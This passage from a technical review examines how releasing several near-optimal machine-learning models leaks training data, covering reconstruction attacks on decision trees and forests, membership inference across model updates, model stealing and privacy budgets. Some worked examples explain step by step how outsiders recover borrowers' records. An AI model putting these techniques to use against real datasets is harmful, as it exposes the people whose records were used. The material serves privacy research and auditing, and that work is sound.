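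Bootstrap sampling helps protect the training data because the attacker doesn't know how many times each tree uses each record. With 100 records, a tree on average leaves out about 37 of them, uses another 37 once and uses the rest more than once. DRAFT allows up to seven uses per record and looks for the dataset with the most probable pattern of repetitions. When the researchers supplied a pattern worked out from the real data, recovery came much closer to 100%.

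A rebuilt record has no name attached, but an attacker who already knows enough about a person could recognise their record and learn the rest of what it contains. When the researchers gave DRAFT some features of every record, it also made fewer errors on the remaining features. Giving it some complete records did little to help it rebuild the other records.

### Forests trained with differential privacy

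*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapts the attack to forests with a formal privacy guarantee. Training chooses the questions in these forests at random, without using the data, and then adds random noise to every count. The trees share one privacy budget, so each tree in a forest of ten gets a tenth of it and needs ten times as much noise as a single tree would.

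The adapted program looks for the dataset that makes the published noisy counts most probable. It can also work when the number of records is unknown, usually with similar errors. The table gives the reconstruction error for forests of depth-5 trees trained on 100 COMPAS records. Random guessing has an error of 21%.

| Privacy budget | 1 tree | 5 trees | 10 trees | 20 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
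| 0.1 | 28% | 21% | 29% | 37% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| 5 | 18% | 8% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| 30 | 19% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

With a privacy budget of 5, adding trees helps the attacker until there are about ten, and adding more makes reconstruction harder. In a forest of 30 trees, the noise changes each count by about 6 on average. But 100 records spread over 32 leaves and two outcomes give an average count of less than 2, so the noise hides most of the information.

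Gorgé and colleagues conclude that only forests that predicted no better than a constant were fully robust to the attack. Their detailed results include a few exceptions, mostly forests with a single tree or with 20 to 30 trees.

These results are consistent with the differential privacy guarantee. With a privacy budget of 5, one person's record can make a result up to 148 times as likely, which is a weak limit. An attacker can also do better than random guessing without violating the guarantee, because a model can reveal what people in the data have in common.

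Random guessing is also a weak baseline because it ignores how common each value is. If 90% of people have a trait, someone who knows this and always guesses "yes" has an error rate of about 10%, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. An error of 15% instead of 21% could therefore come partly from knowledge of the population. An error of zero on 15 or more features is much harder to explain this way.

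Reconstruction is also possible while a model is still in training. *TimberStrike* (2025) attacks boosted trees during federated learning. One participant estimates another's records from the splits and statistics that the other shares. Each round of training adds trees, which makes the reconstruction more accurate.

### What one small tree can reveal

The trees in a random forest can be large, whereas a lender that wants an interpretable model might publish a tree with five leaves. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a tree can't reveal much, by counting how many different trees training could return. If there are K possibilities, learning which tree came out gives an outsider at most log₂ K bits of information about the data. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For trees with l leaves and d yes-or-no features, the count is at most

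K = C(l − 1) × (2d)^(l − 1) × 2^l

Here C(l − 1), a Catalan number, is the number of possible shapes. Each of the l − 1 splits uses one of d features in one of two directions, and each leaf predicts one of two outcomes. With five leaves and the 15 features of COMPAS, this gives

14 × 30⁴ × 2⁵ ≈ 363 million trees, or about 28 bits

A table of 100 records with 15 features and an outcome can hold up to 1,600 bits, so the tree reveals less than 2% of that. A sixth leaf would add between 7 and 8 bits.

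This calculation leaves out the counts in the leaves, which DRAFT needs. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to distribute 100 records over five leaves and two outcomes, so the counts can provide up to 42 additional bits of information. Publishing them can therefore reveal more than publishing the tree itself.

A limit on the total also doesn't protect everyone equally. If only one borrower falls into a leaf, the counts reveal that borrower's outcome and their answers to all the questions leading there. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) found that models contained much more information about some training examples than others.

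That paper also compared optimal trees with trees built by the usual method, which picks the question that looks best at each step without looking ahead. The optimal trees were much more accurate than the usual trees of the same size, but they also contained more information about their training data. When both kinds of tree were equally accurate, the optimal trees contained less. A small optimal tree is therefore a good choice for privacy if a lender wants to publish one tree of a given accuracy.

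### Releasing trees from a Rashomon set

The limit for a single tree soon stops being useful when an institution releases several trees. For 57 trees with five leaves, the limits add up to more than the 1,600 bits in the data, even without the counts. Near-optimal trees have a lot in common, so together they reveal less than this sum, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

Hsu and colleagues therefore ran DRAFT on near-optimal trees. They drew 100 records from each of their six datasets and listed the trees with a maximum depth of 5 and a tolerance of 0.02. The lists contained between about 6,400 and 29,400 trees on average. They gave DRAFT the best tree, then added others until it had 200, and measured the error as the collection grew. They repeated this with five different samples from each dataset.

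The attacker benefits because every tree uses every record exactly once, as in a forest without bootstrap sampling. However, the trees are small, and the attacker has to guess any feature that none of them uses.

The researchers first compared two ways of choosing the next tree. One picked the tree whose predictions were closest to those of the best tree, and the other picked the tree furthest from those already chosen. Reconstruction errors were lower with the distant trees on all six datasets, so these trees leaked more about the training data.

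They then sorted all the trees by their distance from the best one and picked trees at even intervals. On COMPAS, selecting more than two trees this way always brought the error more than 35% below the baseline for that dataset, which was presumably random guessing. On Diabetes, even 120 trees did not reduce the error that much, probably because the diabetes data have 82 features and COMPAS has only 15, so small trees cover far less of the diabetes data.

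The evenly spaced trees leaked more than the closest or the most distant ones, and randomly selected trees leaked about as much as evenly spaced ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the closest and most distant trees each come from limited parts of the set, while evenly spaced trees represent it better.

The result complicates the broader conclusion that variety increases leakage, because the trees whose predictions differed most did not leak the most. Distance between predictions is not a reliable measure of leakage. For example, the two loan trees with the same questions in opposite order make the same prediction for everyone, yet their counts reveal more together than separately. An institution should therefore run the attack on the exact trees it plans to publish rather than judge the release by predictions alone.

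Another comparison added trees in order of size. A single tree with few leaves leaked less than one with many, as the theorem suggests. But as the collections grew, the small trees began to leak more than the large ones. So choosing the simplest trees may protect privacy when an institution publishes one model but harm it when it publishes many.

Hsu and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that small trees differ more in structure and that they generalise better to new cases. The first is more plausible because Ferry and colleagues found no link between how well a forest generalises and how well DRAFT can rebuild its training data.

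### What the average of many models reveals

Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem about leakage that applies to any type of model. Take all applicants with the same features, and let p be the share of them who default. An outsider draws m models at random from a Rashomon set of N models and averages their predictions for these applicants. If the predictions of the whole set have mean μ and variance σ², the expected distance between p and the outsider's average q is at most

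E|p − q| ≤ √[ (p − μ)² + (N − m)σ² / ((N − 1)m) ]

The difference p − μ is the *bias*, the error that remains even if the outsider averages every model in the set. The other term comes from seeing only some of the models, and it shrinks to zero as m approaches N.

Suppose the bias is 0.05, the variance is 0.04 and the set has 1,000 models. The limit is about 0.21 for one released model, 0.08 for ten and 0.05 for a hundred. Most of the drop comes from the first ten models, and releasing the last 900 barely lowers the limit.

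The researchers tested this on five artificial populations whose true rates they knew. They drew samples of 100 records, listed the near-optimal trees and averaged the predictions of more and more of them. In all five populations, the average moved closer to the true rates as they added trees.

But a good prediction model is also supposed to estimate the true rate. If 30% of applicants with a certain income and payment history default, a well-calibrated model should estimate their risk at about 30%. An outsider who learns this number can apply it to anyone with those features, including people who never borrowed from the lender. The number describes the population and doesn't show whether any particular borrower defaulted.

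Hsu and colleagues make this distinction themselves and note that such leakage does not necessarily make it easier to infer whether a record was in the training data. The distinction is less clear when only one person in the data has a particular combination of features, because the rate in the training data is then 0 or 1, depending on that person's outcome. But a small tree usually groups this person with others, so its prediction can be far from that rate. The bias in the formula is then large, and adding models does not reduce it.

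The bias can also be large for common groups. If 30% of a group default and every tree predicts "repaid", the average prediction is 0 and the bias is 0.3. Releasing more such trees reveals nothing further about the default rate.

A companion theorem bounds how much one more model can help, assuming the outsider can choose the weighted average of the models that is closest to the truth. Adding a model brings this best average closer to the truth by at most the new model's distance from the nearest weighted average of the old models. For example, if some weighted average of the old models is within 0.02 of the new one, the new model brings the outsider at most 0.02 closer.

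A new model therefore adds information only if it differs from the old ones, and even then it may add nothing useful. Both theorems cover only predictions, so neither limits what an attacker can learn from the questions and counts inside a tree.

### Larger datasets and missing counts

All the reconstructions from near-optimal trees used 100 records, and a lender may have many thousands. DRAFT succeeded with 1,500 COMPAS records, but it attacked forests whose trees had no depth limit. Those trees could grow with the data and reveal more, while a sparse tree stays small however many records there are, so the attack may not work on sparse trees with 1,500 records.

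As a rough guide, the counting argument implies that 10,000 records with 15 features can hold up to 160,000 bits, while a five-leaf tree trained on them, including its counts, contains at most about 130. Even 200 such trees could reveal no more than 16% of that maximum. Real data contain fewer bits than this because features are related, so the share could be higher. Still, an almost complete reconstruction from a few small trees is much less likely for a large dataset than for a sample of 100.

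A lender could also publish the questions and predictions without the counts, and DRAFT would not work in its current form. Ferry and colleagues leave for future work a version that assumes only that each leaf contains at least one record with the predicted outcome.

Leaving out the counts is a drawback for forests, which normally use them to calculate and average probabilities. Gorgé and colleagues add that auditors often need the counts. But a single tree with yes-or-no predictions works without them. A lender can also give the counts to an auditor in confidence and leave them out of the public version.

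Even without counts, published trees contain some information about the data. An outsider who knows that all of them are near-optimal can rule out any dataset on which one of them would perform badly. For forests, Ferry and colleagues similarly propose ruling out data on which training would have chosen different questions. DRAFT does neither yet, so a stronger attack might achieve lower errors than those in the experiments.

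## Choosing how many models to release

A larger collection of near-optimal trees is more likely to contain one that withstands a given attack, but publishing the collection helps outsiders rebuild the training data. Hsu and colleagues plot both effects on one graph and derive a rule for how many trees to release.

### Plotting robustness against leakage

Hsu and colleagues form each group from trees at evenly spaced ranks, as in their reconstruction tests on 100 records. They rank the trees by distance from the best one. With 1,000 trees, a group of three contains the trees ranked 1, 500 and 1,000, and a group of 100 contains every tenth tree. Every group includes the best tree.

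The researchers measure reconstruction error and accuracy under attack for each group of trees. To measure reconstruction error, they give every tree in the group to DRAFT, the program that rebuilds training data. To measure accuracy under attack, they let an attacker flip one yes-or-no feature per record to fool the best tree, then record the highest accuracy that any tree in the group achieves on the altered records.

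Each group becomes one point on the graph. These invented figures have the typical shape:

| Trees in the group | Reconstruction error | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 4 | 24% | 55% |
| 8 | 22% | 62% |
| 16 | 20% | 64% |
| 32 | 18% | 65% |

### The slope as an exchange rate

To compare datasets, Hsu and colleagues fit a straight line through the points:

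best accuracy under attack ≈ β × reconstruction error + constant

The slope β is about −2 on COMPAS, so when a larger group of models lowers the reconstruction error by one percentage point, the best accuracy under attack rises by about two points. On FICO the slope is about −1, so the same loss of privacy comes with about half the gain in accuracy.

Hsu and colleagues call the steep slope efficient and conclude that on FICO the privacy loss outweighs the gain in robustness. The slope alone isn't enough to support this conclusion, because privacy is measured as the share of features an attacker gets wrong, while robustness is measured as the share of altered records a tree classifies correctly. A lender that worries more about fraud than about leaks might accept losing one point of privacy to gain one point of robustness.

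A straight line also doesn't show where the gains occur. In the invented example, the slope is about −4.3, but going from one tree to two gains ten points of accuracy for each point of reconstruction error, while going from 16 to 32 gains only half a point. A lender that already has 16 trees in its group should use the half-point figure rather than the average.

### The selection rule

The rule sets two upper limits on the size of the group and takes the smaller one.

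The privacy limit is the largest group whose reconstruction error is no more than 35% below a baseline. If E(N) is the error for N trees, the condition is

E(N) ≥ (1 − 0.35) × baseline

In the invented example, the baseline is 30%, so the error must be at least 19.5%. The group of 16 trees meets this condition and the group of 32 does not, so the privacy limit is 16 trees.

The other limit is the *knee*, the point where the curve bends most and further gains in robustness become small. The Kneedle algorithm locates it by rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 and finding the point furthest above the straight line between the two ends of the curve. In the example, this is the group of four trees, which gives 78% of the total gain in accuracy with 40% of the total loss of privacy. The rule therefore selects four trees.

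Hsu and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset | Privacy limit | Knee | Trees to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The diabetes data are hard to reconstruct, so the number of trees to release depends on the knee, the point where robustness levels off. Releasing another 108 trees would stay within the privacy limit but hardly improve robustness. Bank Marketing follows the same pattern. On COMPAS, reconstruction error falls so quickly that the release reaches the privacy limit at two trees, well before robustness levels off. On FICO and Adult, the knee and the privacy limit are close together.

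COMPAS has a steeper slope than FICO but still gets the smaller group of models. A steep slope means that robustness rises a lot with each increase in leakage, but the privacy limit depends only on the amount of leakage.

### What the numbers depend on

Hsu and colleagues describe the 35% as illustrative and expect institutions to set their own tolerance. In the invented example, a tolerance of 20% would lower the privacy limit from 16 trees to four, and a tolerance of 10% would lower it to one.

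The baseline matters just as much, but Hsu and colleagues call it "dataset-specific" without defining it. If it is random guessing, which gets about 21% of the features wrong on COMPAS, the rule allows an error as low as 13.7%, or about two wrong features out of 15 for the average person. Since this is an average, some people's records could be entirely correct. Hsu and colleagues write that the limit preserves "plausible deniability", but they don't calculate how 35% relates to what an attacker could prove about anyone.

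The limits also come from samples of 100 records, so a lender with 10,000 records can't adopt the numbers in the table and would have to draw its own curve. That may be difficult, because DRAFT can handle only a few hundred trees and slows down as the number of records grows. Using small samples instead would probably exaggerate the leakage.

Releasing trees in stages creates another difficulty. The evenly spaced group of three contains the trees ranked 1, 500 and 1,000, but the group of four contains roughly those ranked 1, 334, 667 and 1,000. A lender that publishes the first group and later replaces it with the second has published five different trees, and the curve does not cover that combination.

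The rule also sets only the number of trees to release, but which trees are released matters too. Hsu and colleagues built groups from the trees closest to the best one, and from trees as far apart as possible. They found a trade-off between robustness and privacy each time, but its extent varied, especially on COMPAS and Adult. On Bank Marketing and Diabetes, some groups were both robust and hard to reconstruct data from. An institution with similar data could avoid much of the trade-off by comparing different groups of the same size.

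### Two different attackers

The two axes of the graph are based on attackers with different knowledge. The attacker who rebuilds the data has every tree in the group, while the attacker who alters the records knows only the best tree. If a lender publishes four trees, an attacker can prepare for all four, and the measured accuracy may be too high. If the lender keeps three of them private, outsiders cannot use those three to rebuild its data.

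Joint attacks weakened as the number of trees grew, which partly addresses the first concern. However, that experiment did not use the evenly spaced groups that the selection rule is based on.

Reactive robustness only requires the institution to have another suitable tree. The privacy loss shown in the graph comes from giving trees to outsiders. Whether an institution must accept this privacy loss to gain robustness depends on whether it keeps its alternative trees private, rotates them in service or publishes them.

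### Keeping models privately

Private trees leak nothing to the public unless someone steals or shares them, which becomes more likely as more employees and contractors have copies.

Publishing only one of many models can still reveal a little about the training data, because the choice of model depends on that data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) showed that a few unusual people in the data can noticeably change which training settings perform best. This leakage is limited if every training run is differentially private. Suppose a lender trains 100 models with a privacy budget of 0.1 each. If it publishes all of them, the privacy losses add up to at most 10. If it instead trains a random number of models and publishes only the best, the limit is a constant multiple of 0.1. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives tripling as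 an example, which would make the limit 0.3, and describes a case in which the true loss almost reaches the theoretical limit. The near-optimal trees of Hsu and colleagues have no differential privacy guarantee, so these limits do not apply to them.

Keeping the collection private creates a different risk for the people being assessed, because the institution can pick the model that suits its interests. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, simulated a developer who trains thousands of plausible models and searches for one that reverses a particular decision. The model's error, measured by the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, had to be within 1% of the error of a model chosen in good faith. Such a model existed for 12.8% of applicants in FICO's home-equity data and 38.4% of defendants in the COMPAS data. Additional checks on ranking, calibration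 and differences between groups reduced these shares to 9.3% and 22.9%.

A lender in a dispute with a rejected applicant could therefore search its stored models for one that also refuses the loan, and present it as evidence that the refusal was sound. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions so that a court or regulator can judge the decision by the model that produced it. This is especially important for institutions that switch models often.

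### Rotating models in service

*Morphence-2.0* (2022) is a defence that answers queries from a pool of models on a schedule and replaces the pool when it expires. All models in a pool come from the same base model, so attacks transfer easily between them. To compensate, the system trains some of them against attacks. With ten models per pool and a new pool every month, outsiders could query 120 models a year. If each one counted as a release, the lender would exceed the COMPAS limit of two on the first day.

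But someone who queries a tree sees only its predictions, and DRAFT needs the tree's splits and leaf counts. The privacy loss from rotation therefore depends on how much of the tree an outsider can work out from its predictions.

Outsiders can often recover a tree's questions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack that uses detailed confidence scores to recognise which leaf an input has reached, then varies the input to find the questions on the path to that leaf. It also cites earlier work showing that an attacker can recover a tree with yes-or-no features and outcomes by querying it and seeing only the predicted labels. The near-optimal trees in these experiments are of this type.

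Explanations make a model easier to copy. Some services tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses such explanations to copy a decision tree with fewer queries than earlier attacks. The copy makes the same prediction as the original for every possible input, but it doesn't need to contain the same questions in the same order, so it may reveal less about the training data than the original.

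Precise risk scores can even reveal the counts. Suppose the lender with 100 past loans uses the tree that splits on missed payments and then on high debt, and its website reports the share of defaulters in the applicant's leaf. For borrowers who missed no payment, the score is 0.10769, or 7/65. An outsider who knows there are 100 records can deduce that this leaf contains 65 of them, because no other number up to 100 gives this share. The other two leaves have scores of 1/3 and 4/5, so the remaining 35 records can be divided between them in only two ways. If the website reports "11%" or only the decision, this calculation no longer works.

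Copies of neural networks are less certain. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied small networks through queries and used dropout to generate thousands of variants of each copy. On a census task about income, most variants agreed with the original network on more than 85% of people. Even when the researchers removed very few neurons, some variants disagreed with the copy on 8 to 10% of people. Someone who can only query a network therefore can't be sure which of many similar models they have copied, but publishing the network removes that uncertainty.

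### Publishing models

The reconstruction errors on the graph apply directly to publication, provided the institution publishes the counts along with the trees. They also apply if a law or contract requires it to publish every model it uses, because each switch then adds a tree to the public collection. With a limit of two trees, as on COMPAS, the institution could switch only once.

Without such a duty, the institution can apply the two limits separately, using the knee as a guide to how many trees to keep ready and the privacy limit to cap how many it publishes. On COMPAS, it could keep seven or more trees and publish at most two, which avoids giving up robustness to protect the data. Using the smaller number for both makes sense only if the institution publishes every tree it might use.

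Hsu and colleagues advise keeping a varied set of models in-house and releasing little of it. An institution could publish a few representative models, or look for a "sweet spot" between transparency and privacy. Hsu and colleagues also expect the internal set to help with reproducibility, since it changes little when the data change slightly.

An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine the whole set without making it public. An auditor who already has the training data learns of no further records from the trees. The auditor can test the planned release with DRAFT and can publish findings, such as the share of people who receive conflicting decisions, without publishing the trees.

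An institution might prefer to give the auditor all the trees but withhold the data to protect privacy. With a small dataset, this could fail, because the auditor could rebuild many of the records from the trees and their counts. The institution would then have to leave out the counts or treat the trees as confidential too.

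## Testing for membership when several models are visible

An attacker can harm people through membership inference without reconstructing their records. The result of an audit for this risk depends on which models the auditors train for the test and how many versions of a model an outsider can see.

### What the auditor repeats

For one person and one released model, a membership attack gives a single answer, which is right or wrong. To get a success rate, the auditor has to repeat the attack and vary something. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe the options as games. In each round, the attacker receives a model and a record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. The games differ in what stays the same from round to round:

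| Game | Training data | Random seed | Record | What the success rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | new | new | new | the training method in general |
| Fixed model | same | same | new | the released model, averaged over people |
| Fixed record | new | new | same | one person, averaged over datasets |
| Fixed record and dataset | same, with or without the record | new | same | one person in this dataset, averaged over seeds |

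Only the fixed-model game measures risk from the released model itself, but its result can fail to reveal one high-risk borrower among thousands at low risk. Both games about a particular person require the auditor to train many models. They therefore measure risk across a group of models, and the result depends on which group the auditor chooses.

Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, compared two such groups. In the usual evaluation, the auditor draws many datasets from a large pool, adds the person's record to half of them, trains a model on each and runs the attack on all the models. In the proposed evaluation, the auditor trains half of the models on the actual training data and the other half on the same data with someone else's record in place of the person's. Every model gets a new seed. The replacement record also changes each time, but Guépin and colleagues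 find evidence that this second source of variation matters little.

The two evaluations can differ because an unusual record is easier to detect, and how unusual it is depends on the other records. Suppose a lender's data include only one self-employed borrower over 80. Other samples from the same population might include several, so this borrower would not stand out in them. The researchers measure an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a model trained with the record above one trained without it. If the AUC is 0.95 on the lender's data and 0.65 and 0.60 on two other samples, the average is 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.8, the usual evaluation labels this borrower low-risk, although the attack can easily detect their record from the lender's own models.

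The researchers tested image and income classifiers and two programs, Synthpop and Baynet, that learn from real records to generate artificial ones. The table shows the share of high-risk records, as identified by the fixed-dataset evaluation, that the usual evaluation labelled low-risk. The last column uses the share of members that the attack detects at a set false-alarm rate instead of the AUC, and a record counts as high-risk if that share is above 60%.

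| Data and model | Training records | Missed, by AUC | Missed, by detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Synthpop | 1,000 | 94% | 92% |
| Adult, Baynet | 1,000 | 73% | 63% |
| UK census, Synthpop | 1,000 | 94% | 93% |
| UK census, Baynet | 1,000 | 67% | 75% |
| Adult, neural network | 2,000 | 100% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | 10,000 | 40% | 67% |

These percentages concern a small minority of people. For Synthpop on Adult, the AUC averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so few records had an AUC above 0.8. Across all records in that test, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of people, and the largest difference was 0.26.

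The percentages also count only underestimates of the risk. Guépin and colleagues present evidence that the usual figure is the mean of the risks in the individual datasets. If so, it must also overstate the risk for some people, and it pulls extreme values towards the middle. An auditor comparing training methods can use that mean, but a lender deciding whether to release a particular model needs the risk for its own dataset.

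The choice of evaluation matters even more if the attacker already knows the other records. They can then train practice models on the exact dataset, with and without the person, and learn how the models differ. In the fixed-dataset evaluation of Synthpop, this knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.60 to 0.79. The average AUC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 in the usual evaluation, so an auditor using it would have missed most of the added risk.

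By 2024, Ye and colleagues had already described the fixed-dataset game as widely used for auditing differentially private training. *Lost in the Averages* adds a measurement of how much the game changes the result for ordinary models. Running both evaluations on Synthpop and Adult takes about 1.2 processor hours per record, or 1,200 hours for all 1,000 people. The result is still an average over seeds, so a lender can't use it to find which of its near-optimal models exposes a borrower least.

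### Comparing a model before and after an update

Outsiders often see more than one version of a model because institutions retrain on new data. A simple average shows why this is risky. If a lender reports that its 100 borrowers earn £30,000 on average, and then reports £30,200 after adding one borrower, anyone who has both averages, rather than just one, can calculate that the new borrower earns 101 × 30,200 − 100 × 30,000 = £50,200.

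*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to classifiers. Suppose an updated model gives both Farah and George a 90% probability of the outcome they actually had. An attacker who sees only this version can't tell them apart. But if the old version gave Farah 60% and George 89%, Farah's record was probably in the update. The attack computes a membership score from each version and takes the difference or the ratio.

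The attacker needs these detailed scores. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker who learns only whether each version classifies the record correctly gains nothing from the older version. The proof assumes that the older version does equally well on people in the update and people outside it, and that the newer version does better on people in the update.

The most striking result came from a simple classifier trained on 1,000 photographs of clothing and then updated with ten more. An attack using both the original and updated versions correctly classified 79% of photographs as in or out of the update. The best attack using only the updated version was right for 52%, barely better than guessing. When the update contained 320 photographs, the attack using both versions was still right for 70%.

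These figures assume the attacker can calibrate the attack on a batch containing the real update records. A more realistic attacker trains a practice model and uses the threshold that works on that model. The next table shows this attacker's accuracy after the smallest update tested, when the attack uses the ratio of the two versions' losses. The comparison figure is the accuracy of the better of two simple attacks that use only the new version.

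| Data | Update on new records only: one version → both | Update on all records: one version → both |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | 53% → 72% | 52% → 58% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 53% → 68% | 59% → 63% |
| Purchase histories | 51% → 58% | 51% → 54% |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 50% → 60% | 50% → 55% |

When an update adds only a few records, retraining on all the data gives more protection because the model adapts less to the new records. When the update is large, retraining can give less protection, as it did on CIFAR-10.

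With several model updates, the attacker can also try to infer when a record was added to the training data. After eight updates on CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified both membership and timing in 38% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. In a medical dataset, the date of entry could show when someone fell ill.

The risk grows when the new data differ sharply from the old, and such a difference is often the reason an institution retrains. In the largest change tested, from aeroplanes and cats to cars and birds, an attack tuned for precision identified 20% of the update records, and 98% of the records it flagged were from the update.

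### Longer sequences and language models

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, explain why early versions remain useful to an attacker. Suppose a lender publishes a running average ten times, adding 100 borrowers each time. Each person is one of 1,000 in the final average. But an attacker can use the averages published just before and just after someone joined to calculate the exact average of that person's group of 100, where the person stands out more. For averages of normally distributed data, the researchers prove that no other release helps an attacker who knows when the person might have joined. This attack therefore stays equally strong however many releases follow, while an attack on the final average weakens.

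The auditor can exploit this by inserting an artificial record, called a canary, into a chosen update. The auditor repeats the training many times, with and without the canary, and measures how often the attack flags it. Suppose the attack flags the canary in 20% of runs that contain it and in 1% of runs that do not. Under the basic version of differential privacy, these rates can differ by a factor of at most e^b, so the privacy budget b must be at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3. This would refute a developer's claim that the budget is 1. The auditor also has to allow for chance in the measured rates. Michel and colleagues ran 1,900 rounds per audit.

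The experiments used classifiers of clothing photographs, trained with a budget of 8 and released in two, five or ten versions. Only the attack that compared the weights before and after the insertion kept producing a lower bound above zero as the number of releases grew. An auditor who examines only the last version could therefore miss a leak that comparing versions would reveal.

The timing is harder to infer when records can leave the data as well as enter. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with image classifiers and three small language models trained to classify text (Pythia-70M, T5 and GPT-2 Small). The language models went through 80 updates, each adding some records and removing others.

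In one example, the researchers removed a sentence from Pythia's training data at update 36 and put it back at update 70. The model's confidence about the sentence settled quickly after insertion but kept fluctuating after removal. An attack that looked for the largest change between neighbouring versions placed the return at update 40, and one that tested each version separately placed it at update 46, both too early. Fu and colleagues instead train a practice sequence of models, then train a small network to detect when data was added or removed from the confidence scores in a window of versions. They report that this method outperforms the simpler attacks by a wide margin and also works on large generative language models.

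This is consistent with the result of Michel and colleagues, whose attacker knows which update to examine and uses a canary that affects only that update. An attacker who doesn't know which update to examine needs more versions to tell a real entry from ordinary fluctuation.

Some providers keep dated versions of a model online, which makes them easy to compare. If a person has their record deleted but the old version stays available, an outsider can look for signs of the deletion. Withdrawing old versions helps only against outsiders who have not already saved the models' answers. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, returning only labels, using dropout or training with differential privacy reduced the risk, but often made the models less useful.

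All these attacks depend on a change in the training data. Near-optimal trees from one list are all trained on the same data, so an attacker can't use them to compare models from before and after a person's record was added. A lender that switches trees after an attack doesn't make that comparison possible unless it also retrains on new records.

### Why similar sets do not guarantee privacy

Hsu and colleagues argue that a Rashomon set can hide whether a record was in the training data. They reason that two large datasets differing in a few records have nearly identical Rashomon sets, so publishing the set reveals little about any one record. They write that this "aligns with the intuition behind differential privacy".

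Listing every near-optimal tree rests on an intuition similar to that of differential privacy, but it does not provide the same guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of a random output. A program that lists every near-optimal tree is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same list. If removing one record changes even one tree on the list, the probability of the original list falls from 1 to 0, which no finite privacy budget allows.

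This happens in the example of the 100 past loans. The set has four trees. Two predict default for borrowers with a missed payment and high debt, and each makes 16 errors. The other two predict default for borrowers with a missed payment and a new job, and each makes 17 errors, which is exactly the limit. Removing one borrower who missed a payment, had high debt and no new job, and repaid leaves 99 loans. The first pair was wrong about this borrower and the second pair was right, so the first pair now makes 15 errors and the second still makes 17. The gap in error rate grows from 0.010 to 0.020, and the second pair drops out of the set.

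Someone who knows the other 99 records can run the program on them and get two trees. If the lender has published four, the hundredth borrower was in the data. Publishing one randomly chosen tree from the list would not restore the guarantee, because it has a 50% chance of being one of the two extra trees if this borrower is in the data and no chance otherwise.

The theorem behind the argument guarantees that every old tree stays in the set only if the tolerance is widened by 2K/n, where K of the n records have changed. With 100 records, one change requires an extra 0.02. Hsu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.02 in their reconstruction tests, so that tolerance would have to double for the guarantee to hold.

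With 10,000 records, the extra tolerance is only 0.0002, but changing one record is still likely to change a long list. Suppose the list contains 800,000 trees with the same number of leaves, spread evenly over the 101 error counts that a tolerance of 0.01 allows. Almost 8,000 trees are then exactly at the limit, and each drops out if the changed record makes it slightly worse relative to the best tree. The two lists would still be about 99% identical, but an attacker who knows all the other records needs only one difference between the lists to tell the two datasets apart.

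An attacker without that knowledge could probably do little with such a small change. The argument of Hsu and colleagues is therefore a reason to expect low membership risk from ordinary attackers when the dataset is large, but it can't replace a test or a formal guarantee.

One such test used small neural networks and datasets about irises, wheat seeds and wines. The near-optimal networks were sampled by adversarial weight perturbation, and their losses could be up to 30% above the lowest. The attack guessed that a record was in the training data if the loss on it was low. Risk sometimes rose as the attacker saw more networks, but the pattern differed between datasets.

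Releasing more models never makes the best possible attack worse, because an attacker can always ignore the extra ones. A fall in this simple attack's success therefore doesn't mean that releasing more models makes people safer. The uneven results show that the attack combines information from several networks poorly. One possible reason is that the perturbed networks fit the training data less closely than the original, which weakens the signal in the loss.

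Hsu and colleagues left their ten image classifiers out of the privacy test. They expected leakage to vary little among them because the classifiers share a frozen pretrained network.

### How privacy budgets add up

A lender that wants a guarantee for several models can train each one with differential privacy, but the budgets add up. If each of ten models has a budget of b and its own independent noise, their factors of e^b multiply:

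e^b × e^b × … × e^b = e^(10b)

Ten models with a budget of 0.1 each have a total budget of 1. Jagielski and colleagues translate a budget into a limit on an attacker's precision, the share of "in the data" guesses that are correct. If half of the tested people were in the data, precision with a budget of b can be at most e^b/(1 + e^b).

| Release | Total budget | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
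| 1 model with budget 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 models with budget 0.1 each | 1 | 73% |
| 10 models with budget 1 each | 10 | over 99.99% |

The last limit is too weak to protect anyone. Real attacks may be less successful than it allows. With a budget of 1.1 on the clothing photographs, the limit is 75%, while the best attack by Jagielski and colleagues reached 63%. But a lender that relies on this gap no longer has a guarantee, because a better attack could close it.

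Privacy budgets don't have to be added together if each person's record is used to train only one model. Michel and colleagues used this rule in their experiments by dividing the data into separate parts, one for each training phase. Ten models, each trained on a separate tenth of the data with a budget of 1, have a total budget of 1, but each is likely to be less accurate because it learns from fewer records. The models in a Rashomon set are all trained on the same data, so a lender that trains them privately has to add up their budgets.

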